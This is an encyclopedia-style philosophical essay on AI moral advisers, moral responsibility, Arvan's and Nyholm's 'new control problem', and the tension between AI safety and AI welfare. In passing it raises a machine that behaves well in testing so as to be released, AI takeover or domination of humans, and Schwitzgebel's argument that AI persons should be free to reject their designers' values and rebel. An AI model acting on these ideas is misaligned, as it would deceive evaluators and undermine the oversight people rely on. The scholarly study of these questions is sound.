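# Artificial Moral Advisers, Control and Responsibility

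## Moral agents, moral advisers and the conditions of responsibility

An artificial moral adviser is an AI system that gives a person moral guidance but leaves the decision to them. Examples include a general chatbot, when someone asks it whether to report a colleague or how to share the care of an ageing parent, and hospital software that ranks patients for a scarce treatment. The subject draws on machine ethics, the study of how machines can behave morally, and on the much older philosophy of responsibility, which studies when a person deserves praise or blame. Several parties shape a choice made on such advice: the user, the system, the developer (the company that builds the system) and the deployer (the organisation that supplies it for a purpose). If the choice turns out badly, it may be unclear who is responsible, and for which part.

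### Four kinds of ethical agent

An artificial moral agent is a machine built to behave in line with moral requirements, whether or not it is truly a moral agent. The definition leaves this open because philosophers disagree about what moral agency requires. On the weakest view, anything that can conform to moral rules is a moral agent. On the Kantian view, an agent must also be able to act for the sake of the moral law. In *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem*, Marcus Arvan (2022) uses the phrase as a term of art for the machines studied in machine ethics and sets aside which of them really are moral agents.

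James Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) sets out an influential classification of these machines. An ethical impact agent is anything whose behaviour has good or bad consequences for people, intended or not, such as a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has moral considerations, usually about safety, built into its design, like the cockpit alarm that sounds when an aircraft flies too near the ground. An explicit ethical agent can identify the ethically relevant information in many sorts of situation and work out what should be done, even when principles conflict. Moor's example is the robots of Isaac Asimov's stories, which consult three laws before they act. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity for thoughts that are about something). Normal adult humans are the model, and Moor thought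 it unlikely that machines would become full ethical agents in the foreseeable future, if ever.

The boundaries between these types are looser than the list suggests. In an earlier version, *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor (2007) allowed that one machine could belong to several types and that implicit and explicit agents may sometimes differ only in degree. He also wrote that an explicit agent has general principles "or at least act[s] as if it had" them, words he dropped two years later. Moor thought of explicit agents as futuristic, but a present-day chatbot will give a moral verdict, with reasons, on almost any situation a user describes. It therefore probably counts as an explicit agent on the 2007 wording. On the later wording, whether it counts depends on what goes on inside the model, which is much harder to settle.

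### Acting and advising

Moor's types classify machines by what goes into their behaviour, not by whether a person or a machine takes the final action, and he counted a computer that serves as an ethical adviser among his robots. Who takes the final action matters a good deal for responsibility. When a self-driving car brakes, the machine's output takes effect on the road without a person acting on it, whereas an adviser's output changes nothing until a person acts on it.

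Corti, which listens in on emergency calls, is a clear example of a system that supports a human decision. It correlates the caller's breathing and speech with the risk of a heart attack and presents the result to the operator. *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* uses this example to argue that machines in life-and-death settings need not take on moral roles, because the operator remains in charge and holds all of the responsibility.

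That seems right for Corti, which estimates a medical fact. But a system that recommends which of two people should get treatment gives a moral verdict, or at least a recommendation that contains one. *The regulation of artificial intelligence in intensive care units* (2026) warns that software which influences the order of patients may make ethically contentious choices about who receives care first. Such a system's recommendation still has moral content if a human signs off on it. Advising can also amount to acting in practice, if the staff accept every ranking that appears on the screen.

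Moor distinguished whether a machine is competent to make a decision from whether people should let it. A robot might be perfectly able to choose someone's next meal, but she could still justifiably prefer to choose it herself. He thought there could be exceptions, such as after Hurricane Katrina, when the human relief effort went badly wrong and a machine might have made the triage decisions more competently and fairly. An adviser looks like a compromise, since it contributes whatever competence it has and leaves the decision with a person. But whether the decision really stays with that person is a question about control.

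### The standard control problem

The standard control problem is how humans can keep control over capable AI systems, and concern about it predates the term "artificial intelligence". Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. In 1960 Norbert Wiener warned that if people cannot effectively interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want. Nick Bostrom extended the concern to systems far more intelligent than humans, and distinguished remedies that limit what a system can do from remedies that shape what it aims at. Stuart Russell compares the problem to that of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for and starved. As Arvan summarises it, Russell proposes an AI whose sole objective is to satisfy human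 preferences, but which starts out uncertain what those preferences are and learns about them only from records of human behaviour. This work treats human control mainly as a means to safety, whereas Arvan's "new control problem" concerns how much control humans and human-like machines may rightly have over each other.

The user can always stop consulting an adviser, so it has not taken control of anything in the sense that troubled Turing. But Wiener's point applies in full, because the priorities a developer builds into an adviser may differ from those of the user, who may have no way of telling.

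### The last intensive-care bed

Suppose a doctor has one intensive-care bed left and two patients who need it. An advisory system that the hospital has licensed from its developer recommends giving the bed to the first patient. The doctor agrees and does so, and the second patient dies. The recommendation turns out to have rested on a weighting of values that nobody on the ward knew about.

The case is invented, but people already make serious decisions using software whose workings they cannot see. Judges in several American states use risk scores in sentencing and parole decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes a 2016 investigation of one such algorithm, based on the scores of 7,000 defendants. The investigators reported that the scores predicted reoffending poorly and seemed racially biased. The more relevant finding here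 is that the judges did not fully understand how the algorithm calculated its probabilities, partly because it was proprietary. That finding holds even if the investigators were wrong about the scores' accuracy and bias.

*Diffused responsibility* gives a closer parallel from medicine, in which a clinician follows an AI recommendation for surgery over radiotherapy, although the patient's health made surgery risky, and the patient is harmed. The clinician may even have disagreed with the recommendation but followed it because the system had always been right before. In that example the advice fails by a medical standard. The intensive-care case is worse in one respect, since there may be no such standard. A weighting might favour the patient with more years of life ahead over the patient in more immediate danger, or the reverse, and reasonable people defend both. The ward may simply have gone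 wrong by applying a moral view that nobody there had chosen or had the chance to reject.

Some facts that could matter a good deal are unknown. It is unclear whether the doctor would have picked the first patient unaided, whether the company had documented the weighting, and whether anyone at the hospital had asked for the documentation. It is not even certain that the bed would have saved the second patient.

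### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually set two conditions for holding a person morally responsible for an action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), each is necessary and the two together are sufficient. The control condition requires that the agent could choose and guide what she did. The epistemic condition requires that she knew, or should have known, what she was doing and why it mattered morally.

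One traditional view is that the control needed for responsibility is the ability to have done otherwise. Harry Frankfurt challenged this view in 1969 with an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes. Black wants Jones to perform a certain action and can interfere with Jones's thinking, if necessary, to make sure he does. Jones decides on the action by himself, so Black never steps in. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible because he acted on his own. Critics ask how Black could be certain in advance of what Jones would decide. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza concluded from examples like Frankfurt's that responsibility needs only "guidance control". A person has it when her action comes from a process of her own that responds to reasons, including moral ones, so that good enough reasons to act differently could have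 changed the outcome. Someone under hypnosis lacks it because he would do the same thing whatever reasons there were.

A doctor who checks the system's recommendation against what she knows of both patients, and would have departed from it for a good reason, has guidance control even if she ends up agreeing. It is less clear whether a doctor who would have accepted any name on the screen has guidance control, because her choice does not respond to facts about the patients but may respond to evidence that the system is reliable.

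For the epistemic condition, the Encyclopedia uses a gym. John presses a button on the wall, which starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing; she falls and breaks an arm. To be blameworthy, John plausibly has to be aware of four things:

- what he is doing, under the right description (starting the treadmill with Mary on it, as opposed to switching on a light)
- the moral significance of doing it
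- its likely consequences
- the alternatives open to him

All four conditions are disputed. On moral significance, some philosophers require John to believe that the act is wrong, while others require only that he be aware of what makes it wrong, namely that it will hurt Mary. Philosophers usually require that he could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. Some drop the requirement about alternatives.

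The doctor knows that she is giving the bed to the first patient and that the second may die without it, but she does not know that she is putting the hidden weighting into effect. Her responsibility depends largely on which of these is the right description of what she did.

Ignorance does not always excuse. Suppose John mistook the button for a light switch because he had thrown away the gym's instruction booklet unread. Most philosophers would still blame him, because his ignorance resulted from an earlier failure of the kind Holly Smith called a "benighting act". *Artificial intelligence in health care* sets similar limits on both conditions: loss of control excuses a person only if it did not result from recklessness, and ignorance only if it did not result from negligence. So it matters whether someone at the hospital should have asked how the system weighs one patient against another.

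An argument by Michael Zimmerman makes such blame hard to justify. If responsibility requires awareness, John is to blame for throwing the booklet away only if he was aware at the time of what he was risking. If he was not, the blame has to rest on an even earlier failure, which must meet the same requirement. Followed strictly, the argument implies that people are to blame only if they knowingly did wrong at some point, and that much everyday blame is therefore mistaken.

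His opponents think he requires too much awareness. A babysitter who forgets an infant's allergy and feeds her the wrong food seems blameworthy, even if the danger never crossed her mind at the time. Some therefore count dormant beliefs as awareness. This helps explain the babysitter's blame, because she once knew about the allergy, but it does not apply to the ward, where nobody had ever known about the weighting. Blaming the staff for their ignorance requires the stronger claim that having been able to find out is enough. Whether they could have found out depends partly on what the company was willing to disclose.

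### Four senses of responsibility

The word "responsible" covers several different relations between a person and a harm, and arguments about AI often slide from one to another.

Causal responsibility is the least demanding kind. Someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion she had no reason to expect has caused it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that her ignorance may clear her of blame without changing her causal role. Machines can be causally responsible too. Moor held that robots that are not full ethical agents could be responsible in this sense, and that the fitting response was to repair or reprogram them. In the intensive-care case, the doctor's decision, the system's ranking, the company's weighting and the hospital's purchase are all among the causes of the outcome.

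Blameworthiness also requires the two conditions. A person can escape blame through an excuse or an exemption, terms that come from Gary Watson. A person has an excuse when they are generally responsible but were not at fault for a particular act. An exemption concerns the agent, from whom others cannot reasonably demand better, as with a very young child. The doctor would have to plead an excuse. If the system escapes blame, it will presumably be by exemption.

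Answerability is owing an explanation to the people affected. It can fall on someone who did nothing wrong. The second patient's family may fairly ask the doctor why the other patient got the bed, and "the system recommended it" is a poor reply, because it gives no reason for preferring one patient to the other. The reason, such as it is, lies in a weighting that she has never seen. (Many writers would speak of accountability here, but usage varies: *Artificial intelligence in health care* treats the word as a synonym for moral responsibility in general.)

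Legal liability is exposure to a legal penalty or an order to pay compensation. *Artificial intelligence in health care* stresses that it can exist without moral accountability, and vice versa. For example, an employer may have to pay for an employee's mistake that no manager could have prevented. A person who betrays a friend's confidence may deserve blame but face no legal penalty.

These four kinds of responsibility need not fall on the same party. The doctor chose between the patients without knowing about the weighting. The company was in the best position to know about it but never saw the patients. The hospital brought the system onto the ward. The system produced the recommendation, but it may not be the sort of thing that can owe anyone an answer. There may even be what philosophers call a responsibility gap, where someone ought to answer for the death but nobody meets the conditions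 for doing so. Who is to blame for the second patient's death, who owes the family an explanation, and who should have to pay?

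## The new control problem: Arvan's and Nyholm's arguments

The philosopher Sven Nyholm also writes of a "new control problem", but he uses the term for the question of when complete human control over robots and AI is unambiguously good. Arvan's problem concerns control in both directions between humans and human-like machines. Neither is writing about moral advisers. Arvan's machines act in the world for themselves, and Nyholm's main examples are humanoid robots. Their arguments need some adapting before they apply to advice, and some steps are open to doubt even for the machines Arvan and Nyholm had in mind.

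### Arvan's trilemma

Arvan distinguishes three ways to build a machine with general intelligence that behaves morally. An "inhuman" agent learns or follows moral rules without understanding them in anything like the way people do. A "better-human" agent understands them somewhat as people do, but its designers have corrected for sources of human error such as selfishness and weakness of will. A "human-like" agent has a moral psychology broadly like a person's. He argues that each has its own control problem and that nobody yet knows how to solve any of them.

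Arvan's main examples of inhuman agents are Stuart Russell's preference-satisfying AI and a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky would give an AI the single goal of fulfilling humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly the values that people would share after long rational reflection. Arvan objects that neither machine would think about morality as people do. People hold several values at once, such as care, fairness, loyalty and respect for autonomy, and weigh them against each other.

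Russell's machine would learn what people want from the record of human behaviour, which contains wars and genocides as well as the efforts to stop them. Russell recognises the difficulty and adds that the machine should ignore anyone's preference for the suffering of others. But the machine would then have to interpret that instruction. Its designers could fix a strict definition in advance, allow a set amount of flexibility, or have the machine learn how flexible to be. A strict definition soon produces bad results. If suffering means visible distress, the machine would have tried to stop the Allies from fighting the Nazis, and would prevent parents from sending misbehaving children to their rooms. If the aim is to minimise total suffering, it might conclude that enslaving humanity would cause less suffering than leaving people free to start wars.

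The natural fix is to have the machine learn from people, for example by having them score its decisions or judge debates between AI systems. Arvan objects, first, that nobody can be certain what a deep-learning system has learned. Second, moral virtue probably does not reduce to procedures. His third objection is that good behaviour in tests may not carry over elsewhere, just as a child who satisfies parents and teachers may behave quite differently at college. A machine that aims to satisfy human preferences might even behave well in testing in order to be released, since it could do little for anyone before then.

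Some of his evidence is thin. To support the idea that such a machine might shut people inside a pleasant simulation, he cites a 2010 study by De Brigard in which undergraduates imagined that their present lives were virtual and said whether they would disconnect. Only 13% would do so when told that their real lives were as prisoners in a maximum-security prison. This suggests that people will stay in a simulation to avoid prison, but not that people with ordinary lives would choose to enter a simulation, which the machine would have to predict.

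Yudkowsky's proposal has a different weakness. Reflection has led moral philosophers to rival theories, so humanity may have no coherent volition to extrapolate. If it does, that volition could be a form of utilitarianism that favours benevolent tyranny. Arvan claims only that the new control problem is unsolved, and that it gives designers a reason to make their machines more human. He does not claim to have proved that inhuman agents are uncontrollable.

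For better-human agents, Arvan considers Steve Petersen's suggestion to give an AI many modest goals, as people have, and let it reconcile them through reflection. Arvan replies that people regularly reason from ordinary goals to monstrous conclusions. Hitler's arguments in *Mein Kampf* were broadly coherent, and Adolf Eichmann invoked Kant to justify obeying him. Designers would therefore also have to remove faults like hatred and selfishness, and removing one fault can make another worse. A person with no selfishness and no weakness of will may be a saint, but may also be a zealot who would sacrifice millions for a cause. Arvan gives the example of Thanos, the villain of an *Avengers* film, who kills half of all living things so that the rest can live sustainably and dismisses every objection as partiality.

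This reflects a disagreement about what a better human would be. A strict utilitarian thinks better humans would be impartially committed to the greater good, while a libertarian like Robert Nozick thinks they would never sacrifice anyone for it. Whichever view the designers adopt, some people will regard the result as a model of virtue and others as a dangerous fanatic. This is a more serious difficulty than the risk of overcorrection, because it would remain even if designers could remove exactly the faults they meant to.

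The last option is to copy human moral psychology with its faults. Wendell Wallach and Shannon Vallor think AI is unlikely to become reliably ethical without a machine counterpart of human virtue, which includes the ability to find new solutions to moral problems and to criticise one's own outlook. Peter Railton proposes that machines could acquire moral sensitivity as children do, by starting with trust and cooperation and refining them through feedback from others. Arvan is cautiously optimistic about this approach. On his theory, moral thinking grows out of prudence, because people dislike unfair treatment and so benefit in the long run from reasoning about what is fair and negotiating with others over what moral terms mean.

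But a machine built like this would share human failings too. Arvan cites evidence from the psychologist Daniel Batson that people tend to act on self-interest when they think it conflicts with their principles. A human-like agent would presumably do the same, perhaps with far greater abilities. It would also plausibly be a person, with interests and experiences of its own. If such agents were much more capable than humans, they would be tempted to abuse their advantage. If humans protected themselves with kill switches or built-in limits, they would have a power over these agents that they would never let other humans have over them, and they would be tempted to abuse it. Designers could make the agents incapable of objecting, but Arvan thinks this would only enslave their thoughts as well.

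### Why he thinks justice needs rough equality

David Hume and John Rawls held that people can realistically achieve justice only under certain conditions, the "circumstances of justice". In Arvan's summary of Rawls, the objective conditions include people living in the same territory at the same time, with physical and mental powers similar enough that nobody can dominate the rest. The subjective conditions include people having roughly similar needs and interests, and similar shortcomings of knowledge and judgement. Arvan argues that if a few people could foresee the future or control everyone else's actions, they would probably use that power to rule.

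He thinks rough equality is necessary for justice, given what is known about human motivation, but not sufficient, since existing societies mostly have it and are still deeply unjust. Revolutions or foreign armies can remove human tyrants because tyrants are not vastly superior to their subjects. But between humans and vastly more capable machines, whichever side gained the upper hand might keep it for good. Each side would also have a motive to dominate first, if only to prevent the other from doing so.

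Arvan considers four ways of restoring the balance and finds a problem with each:

- Moral enhancement, perhaps through implants that make humans and machines treat each other fairly, risks the same overcorrection as better-human agents. Both sides could also object that it violates their autonomy.
- Limits on the machines' intelligence, or confinement to controlled environments, would mean that society or developers decide what capacities another person may have.
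- Raising human abilities to match the machines' would probably start an arms race.
- Mass surveillance of the machines may itself be unjust if they are persons.

The objection to limiting intelligence seems the weakest. It treats a decision about what to build as an imposition on someone who already exists, but a developer that builds a machine of modest intelligence takes nothing away from it. But bringing someone into existence does not excuse everything that follows. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, imagines parents who have a child only on the understanding that they will give it a happy life and painlessly kill it at nine. They act wrongly, even if the child would rather have existed than not. Limited abilities, however, are hardly comparable to an early death, and every human has them. Arvan says only that the limits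 raise a question of justice, and the answer may be that they are just.

### Does unequal power make justice impossible?

No one seems to have replied directly to Arvan's paper, but other work bears on its weaker steps. In one of these, Arvan infers domination from unequal power. Parents have far more power than their infants, yet most do not tyrannise them. Arvan could answer that parents love their children and that machines would not love humanity. That may be true, but then the argument also depends on what machines would want, not only on what they could do. If Railton is right that machines could learn morality from a starting point of trust, some of them might show as much restraint as a decent adult. Arvan therefore also needs to claim that ordinary human selfishness would survive in machines and that nothing would restrain it.

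Inequality can also go badly without any domination. Conitzer's *Ant Aligned Humans* tells a story about humans who have come to devote their superior abilities to supporting ants. When the ants start dying in large numbers for no obvious reason, the humans do not know what to do, or whether they should do anything. They carry on with their tasks and are not especially troubled, because they are still doing them well. These humans had no wish to rule the ants, so the story suggests that a balance of power might be the wrong safeguard against some failures, although a story cannot show how powerful machines would behave.

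Arvan also presents domination by machines and domination by humans as symmetrical dangers. The researcher Carl Shulman questioned that symmetry in a podcast interview. According to a forum comment in *How do AI welfare and AI safety interact*, he thinks an AI takeover could be even worse for the welfare of AI systems. If he is right, some human control over AI might be in the interests of the AI systems under it, and Arvan's problem would involve less conflict between humans and AI.

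### Would human-like machines be persons?

The step from human-like psychology to personhood is harder to assess. Arvan defines human-like agents by how they understand and apply moral values. He then infers that they would plausibly be persons, because they would be highly intelligent, have interests and probably be conscious. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes ethical agents, which have responsibilities, from ethical patients, which have rights because harm to them matters. A newborn baby is a patient but not an agent, and a machine could conceivably be the reverse if it reasoned well about morality but nothing could go well or badly for it. Arvan's definition establishes only that his machines are agents, but his conclusion requires them to be patients as well.

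Philosophers disagree about what would make a machine a moral patient. In *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, Veit argues that only conscious beings can have welfare, against philosophers who think AI agents could have it without consciousness. *AI Welfare Risks* argues that there is a realistic chance that near-future systems will have welfare on every major theory of well-being, including hedonism, on which only pleasure and pain count. *Against AI Welfare* (2025) rejects the potential for suffering as the test of who is owed care and argues for putting living beings before AI. Schwitzgebel does not expect anyone to settle these questions in the next twenty years and calls even a century optimistic.

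Arvan's new control problem is best read as the conditional claim that if human-like agents are persons, it is wrong for either humans or the agents to dominate the other. The claim still matters because developers may have to decide how to treat such agents before anyone knows whether they are persons.

### Safety measures and the welfare of machines

Arvan's argument requires AI systems to be full persons, but some recent work finds a similar conflict without that requirement. *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?*, by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims (2025), goes through the standard safety measures one by one. The list in MINT Research's *AI Welfare*, a review of the field, includes confining a system, deceiving it about its situation, monitoring its internal workings, altering its values, training it through reinforcement and shutting it down. Doing any of these to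 a human without consent would need a very good justification.

*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) makes the point with an imaginary case. In 2080 a company creates Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain based on scans of thousands of volunteers. Before she can think coherently, she goes through the equivalent of millions of years of brain activity, some of it in states that resemble dreaming or psychosis. Once she is intelligent enough to trigger the safety rules, the company has to put her through adversarial testing in a secure virtual environment. Bradley and Saad describe ten wrongs that developers could easily commit in aligning a system like Emma, involving, for example, wrongful destruction, systematic deception and the infliction of suffering. They think developers should delay such systems until these problems are resolved, but they do not say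 that ethical alignment is impossible.

Their threshold is much lower than Arvan's. On their account, a system merits moral consideration if the evidence leaves a non-negligible probability that it has moral interests. Doubts about machine consciousness therefore weaken their argument less than his. But a small chance that a system has interests does not obviously make confining it as wrong as confining a human being. Emma is also an unusually favourable example, since she resembles a human brain in a way that a chatbot does not.

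Schwitzgebel thinks it would be an atrocity, though a pleasant one, to avoid the conflict by building AI persons who want to serve and enjoy it, even if nobody suffered or rebelled. His example is Klara, the robot companion in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, who is devoted to a human child and wants nothing for herself. He calls an AI safe if people can rely on it not to act against human interests, and aligned if its goals match human goals. He argues that a person with proper self-respect must be able to reject her designers' values and rebel against oppression, and concludes that no AI with human-like moral standing should be safe and aligned.

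He contrasts Klara with a real custodian at his university, who has been content with a modest job since the 1980s. A robot could choose the same life without lacking self-respect, but it would quit if conditions became bad, and it would not give up its motorcycle just because someone else wanted it. A soldier may admirably die to save a child, but dying to save a child's left hand would be a mistake, and a perfectly safe AI would have to make both sacrifices.

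Schwitzgebel accepts that his argument will not persuade classical utilitarians and that there could be exceptions if humanity's survival were at stake. His argument also depends on fairly strong definitions of safety and alignment. Decent human adults are neither safe nor aligned in his sense, yet other people live with them well enough, so an AI with ordinary moral decency might keep its self-respect without being catastrophic. But if Arvan is right, people can live with each other partly because they are roughly equal in power, and humans and AI may not be. Schwitzgebel proposes that designers make AI safe and aligned only if they know that it lacks human-like moral standing.

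Some experimental evidence supports the trade-off. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) reports studies that fine-tuned language models with versions of Constitutional AI, a method of training a model on written principles. The studies found a substantial trade-off between training models in attitudes that would help them flourish, if they had any welfare, and training them in attitudes that reduce the risk they pose to humanity. They also found that making models inherently subordinate to human authorities increased the risk of misuse. The size of the trade-off depends on how the researchers defined and measured both sides, and the results do not show that the models have any welfare.

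Others think the conflict is easy to exaggerate. *Understand, align, cooperate* admits there are real tensions but calls the choice between protecting humans and protecting AI systems a false one, because many of the best measures would do both. *AI Welfare Risks* describes the tension as partial. That seems reasonable, although a single measure can both help AI systems and conflict with their interests. Research into the inner workings of models could reveal whether they have interests, but if they do, Long, Sebo and Sims would count it as a form of surveillance.

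### Nyholm on the value of control

Nyholm asks why people value control and whether more of it is always better. His argument does not depend on machines having interests. His opening example is the Tesla Bot, a humanoid robot Elon Musk announced in August 2021. Musk promised that it would be friendly, weak enough for a person to overpower and slow enough to run away from. These features make sense for safety. But the robot was to have a human shape without a face or a personality, and Nyholm thinks there is something troubling about wanting complete control over a thing in human form, which grows more troubling as the robot becomes more lifelike.

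On his account, control can be more or less direct. A driver controls a car directly by turning the wheel, while a passenger controls it indirectly by giving instructions to a chauffeur. A person cannot simply decide to be in a good mood, but can go for a run that usually brings one on. Control can also be more or less robust. A skilled driver keeps control of the car in bad weather or when tired, and a poor driver may not. Finally, control has at least five dimensions:

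- whether the thing follows the person's values, wishes or instructions
- how well the person understands it
- whether the person can monitor it
- how easily, how often and how precisely the person can intervene
- whether the person can change, update or stop it

Someone who fully had all five, in every kind of circumstance, would have complete control. In practice, people usually have only some of each, and different people may hold different parts. For example, the user, the deployer and the developer of an adviser hold different parts of the control over it.

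Nyholm holds that whether control is good depends on who is controlling whom or what. Many philosophers have valued self-control for its own sake. Kant counted it as part of a person's inner worth, and Jeremy Waldron treats it as an aspect of human dignity. Control over another mature person is generally seen as bad in itself, with slavery as the extreme case. Control over an AI system can be good in itself, and not just as a means to safety, if it amounts to a form of self-control, but it is suspect if the system is a person or symbolises one.

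Nyholm argues that control over a machine can be a form of self-control because people can act through an AI system. Unlike a hammer, the system pursues goals, but these may still be its users' goals, in which case it extends their agency. It can also extend the agency of a group, such as the staff of a hospital. When a person or an organisation loses control of an AI system that they use in this way, they lose control over part of their own conduct, a little like someone who drinks too much and then loses control of a car.

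Nyholm's argument about control over persons relies on symbolism. He doubts that robots will ever have humanlike minds, but he thinks that a person who completely controls a lifelike humanoid symbolizes one person controlling another, which is deeply wrong. He therefore avoids the most doubtful step in Arvan's argument. But his conclusion is weaker, because on this view the robot itself is not wronged, and at times he describes the fault as one of poor taste.

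It would also be unsafe not to control such robots, so their makers would face a dilemma. Nyholm's solution is to avoid building humanoid robots without a very strong reason. He mentions Kaspar, a robot used in experimental therapy with autistic children, as a case where there might be such a reason. He suggests that people who do control humanoids should at least show that they find it distasteful.

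### When control over others is acceptable

A reply published in 2023 challenges Nyholm on two points. The first is the idea of complete control, which nobody has over a human being. Even a jealous partner does not want to control every detail of the other person's behavior, such as how often they blink. Complete control over an AI system would also be undesirable, since much of the benefit of AI comes from not having to direct its every step. People instead want "considerable" control, which is extensive and robust enough for the situation. This correction is useful, but the dilemma remains because considerable control over another person can also be bad.

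The reply also denies that control over other people is wrong by default. Employers direct employees, teachers direct pupils, and the head of a research project makes sure that its members do the work. These roles often require control, within limits that depend on the role's purpose. An employer may check an employee's work but may not interfere with their religion. Control over a humanoid robot might likewise be acceptable if it stayed within the robot's purpose, even though it resembles control over a person.

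Part of Nyholm's view withstands this reply. The examples show that control over a person is not always bad, but the conditions that make it acceptable in those cases are mostly absent with robots. An employee agreed to the job and can leave it. A pupil is under the teacher's authority for a few years and for the pupil's benefit. The reply leaves open whether a robot could ever be said to delegate control voluntarily. A lifelike robot that can never refuse or leave seems to be a better representation of a slave than of an employee. It is less clear how much a representation matters if nobody is harmed. The reply raises the good question of whether the concern is about the robot, the character of the person who controls it, or the other people whom that person might later try to control.

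Under Schwitzgebel and Sebo's (2025) Emotional Alignment Design Policy, an AI system should prompt emotional reactions that fit its actual moral status. For a machine with no inner life, this supports Nyholm's advice against a human appearance. The policy and the advice would diverge if a machine had interests, since a humanlike face might help people to give it the concern it deserved. Schwitzgebel and Sebo worry, however, that this could reinforce a bias in favour of beings that resemble humans.

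### What the arguments imply for advisers

Existing advisers do not fit neatly into Arvan's three kinds. The hospital software that ranked two patients for the last intensive-care bed is inhuman in his terms, because it applies a weighting without understanding why the weighting matters. His fear of an inhuman agent that enslaves people for their own good does not apply to this software, which cannot move a patient without the doctor. His point about interpretation still applies, because a strict rule for saving the most years of life could produce recommendations that nobody on the ward would defend.

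A general chatbot is as hard to place under Arvan's definitions as in Moor's classification, and for the same reason. Unlike Russell's machine, it weighs several values against each other, but the definitions depend on whether it understands those values as people do.

Most people would want a moral adviser of the better-human kind, because there is little point in consulting one with exactly the same failings as its user. A tired or partial person might reasonably hope for an adviser that is neither. But people disagree about what a better human is. An adviser that always puts the greatest total benefit first will seem wise to one doctor and monstrous to another. A doctor who notices the moral view behind the advice can at least overrule it, whereas the victims of Arvan's zealots could not overrule them.

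A human-like adviser would resemble a friend or a colleague. If it were also a person, it would have its own interests, which could influence its advice, and by Schwitzgebel's standard it would have to be free to refuse and to leave. A commercial product that is always available lacks that freedom. Developers therefore have a strong reason not to build such advisers, unless Wallach and Vallor are right that reliable moral judgement requires something close to human virtue.

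Developers could also build a machine that only recognises when a situation is morally sensitive and leaves the moral decision to a human, as *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) describes. On the ward, such a system would warn the doctor that the two patients' claims conflict but would not rank them. It would still embody some view of what counts as morally sensitive, but a much less ambitious one. The same paper suggests that if all the values in a machine's moral model come from humans, humans arguably have indirect control over its decisions. If those humans work for the developer, however, their indirect control offers the user little reassurance.

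Whether consulting an adviser is a form of extended self-control may depend on how the person uses it. Suppose a man has agreed with his sister how they will share the care of their father. Months later he is exhausted and tempted to back out. He asks a chatbot to go through the reasons he gave at the time and test whether they still hold. The goal is his own, he understands the reasons, and he can reject whatever the chatbot adds. This looks like extended self-control, much as a written promise to himself would be. Now suppose that he simply asks what he owes his father and does what the chatbot tells him. He may then have no idea whose values he is acting on. He could close the window at any time in both cases, so the power to stop does not distinguish them.

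Even if an adviser has to serve the user's own values to count as an extension of his agency, it can still tell him that he is wrong, because self-control often means resisting what one wants at the moment for the sake of something one cares about more. If the man cares about treating his sister fairly, a chatbot that points out that he is not doing so opposes his wish but serves his values. Advice that changes the values themselves is a harder case. The new values are plausibly his own if he comes to see the reasons for the change. But if he takes the chatbot's word for it, he adopts a moral judgement without grasping the reasons, which philosophers call moral deference.

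In the intensive-care case, the weighting was hidden from both the doctor and the hospital, so neither exercised extended self-control over it. If the hospital had debated the weighting openly, adopted it and explained it to the staff, following the system's ranking could have been a form of self-control by the hospital, even when the doctor following it had argued for another weighting and lost.

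Nyholm's question of who controls whom also applies to an adviser's developers and users. He and Arvan worry mostly about what people may do to machines and machines to people. But if users adopt the values that a developer has built in, without noticing them or understanding the reasons for them, the developer gains some control over what they do. This would be literal rather than symbolic control over persons, and it would not require the machine to have a mind. Whether it counts as "control" depends on how much the advice changes people's decisions.

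## How AI advice enters a moral choice, and how far it moves people

An adviser's design determines how much of the moral thinking is left to the user. Some advisers take the user's values as given and work out what follows from them, while others only ask questions. In practice, people often use general chatbots, which were not designed to give moral advice. Most experiments on the influence of AI advice have tested a short text that recommends one option, which is simpler than any of these.

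### Advisers fitted to the user's values

In 2015 Julian Savulescu and Hannah Maslen proposed an adviser that calculates with the user's own values. Klincewicz (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement*, describes how it would work. The user gives a weight between 0 and 1 to each value on a list that includes not harming others, legality, fairness and keeping promises. The system estimates how far each course of action open to her would uphold each value, from −1 (fully compromises it) to 1 (fully upholds it). It then adjusts these scores according to her weights and suggests the best course.

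Suppose the system multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results. A user gives a weight of 1 to not harming others and 0.5 to legality, and she can prevent a serious harm only by breaking a law. Breaking the law scores 1 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5. Obeying it scores 1 × (−1) + 0.5 × 1 = −0.5, so the system advises her to break it. If she swapped the two weights, it would advise the opposite. But the user does not set the scores, which matter just as much. If the system rated the harm as minor, with scores of 0.2 and −0.2 instead of 1 and −1, it would advise her to obey the law even with her original weights.

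The system would also adjust the weights to fit what the user does. If her actions put legality ahead of fairness, its later advice would do so too. This is odd for a tool meant to help people live up to their values, because behaviour alone does not show whether someone has changed her mind or had a lapse. Russell's preference-learning machine has much the same problem.

In *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The "Ideal Observer" Meets Artificial Intelligence*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) develop the idea further, as a remedy for ordinary failures of moral judgement. Someone who cares about the environment may not know what her empty cup is made of, or whether anyone recycles what goes into the nearest bin. People with egalitarian principles can still have racist intuitions that distort their judgements. Giubilini and Savulescu model their adviser on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal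 observer", an imaginary judge who knows all the non-moral facts, can keep them all in mind at once, and is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent.

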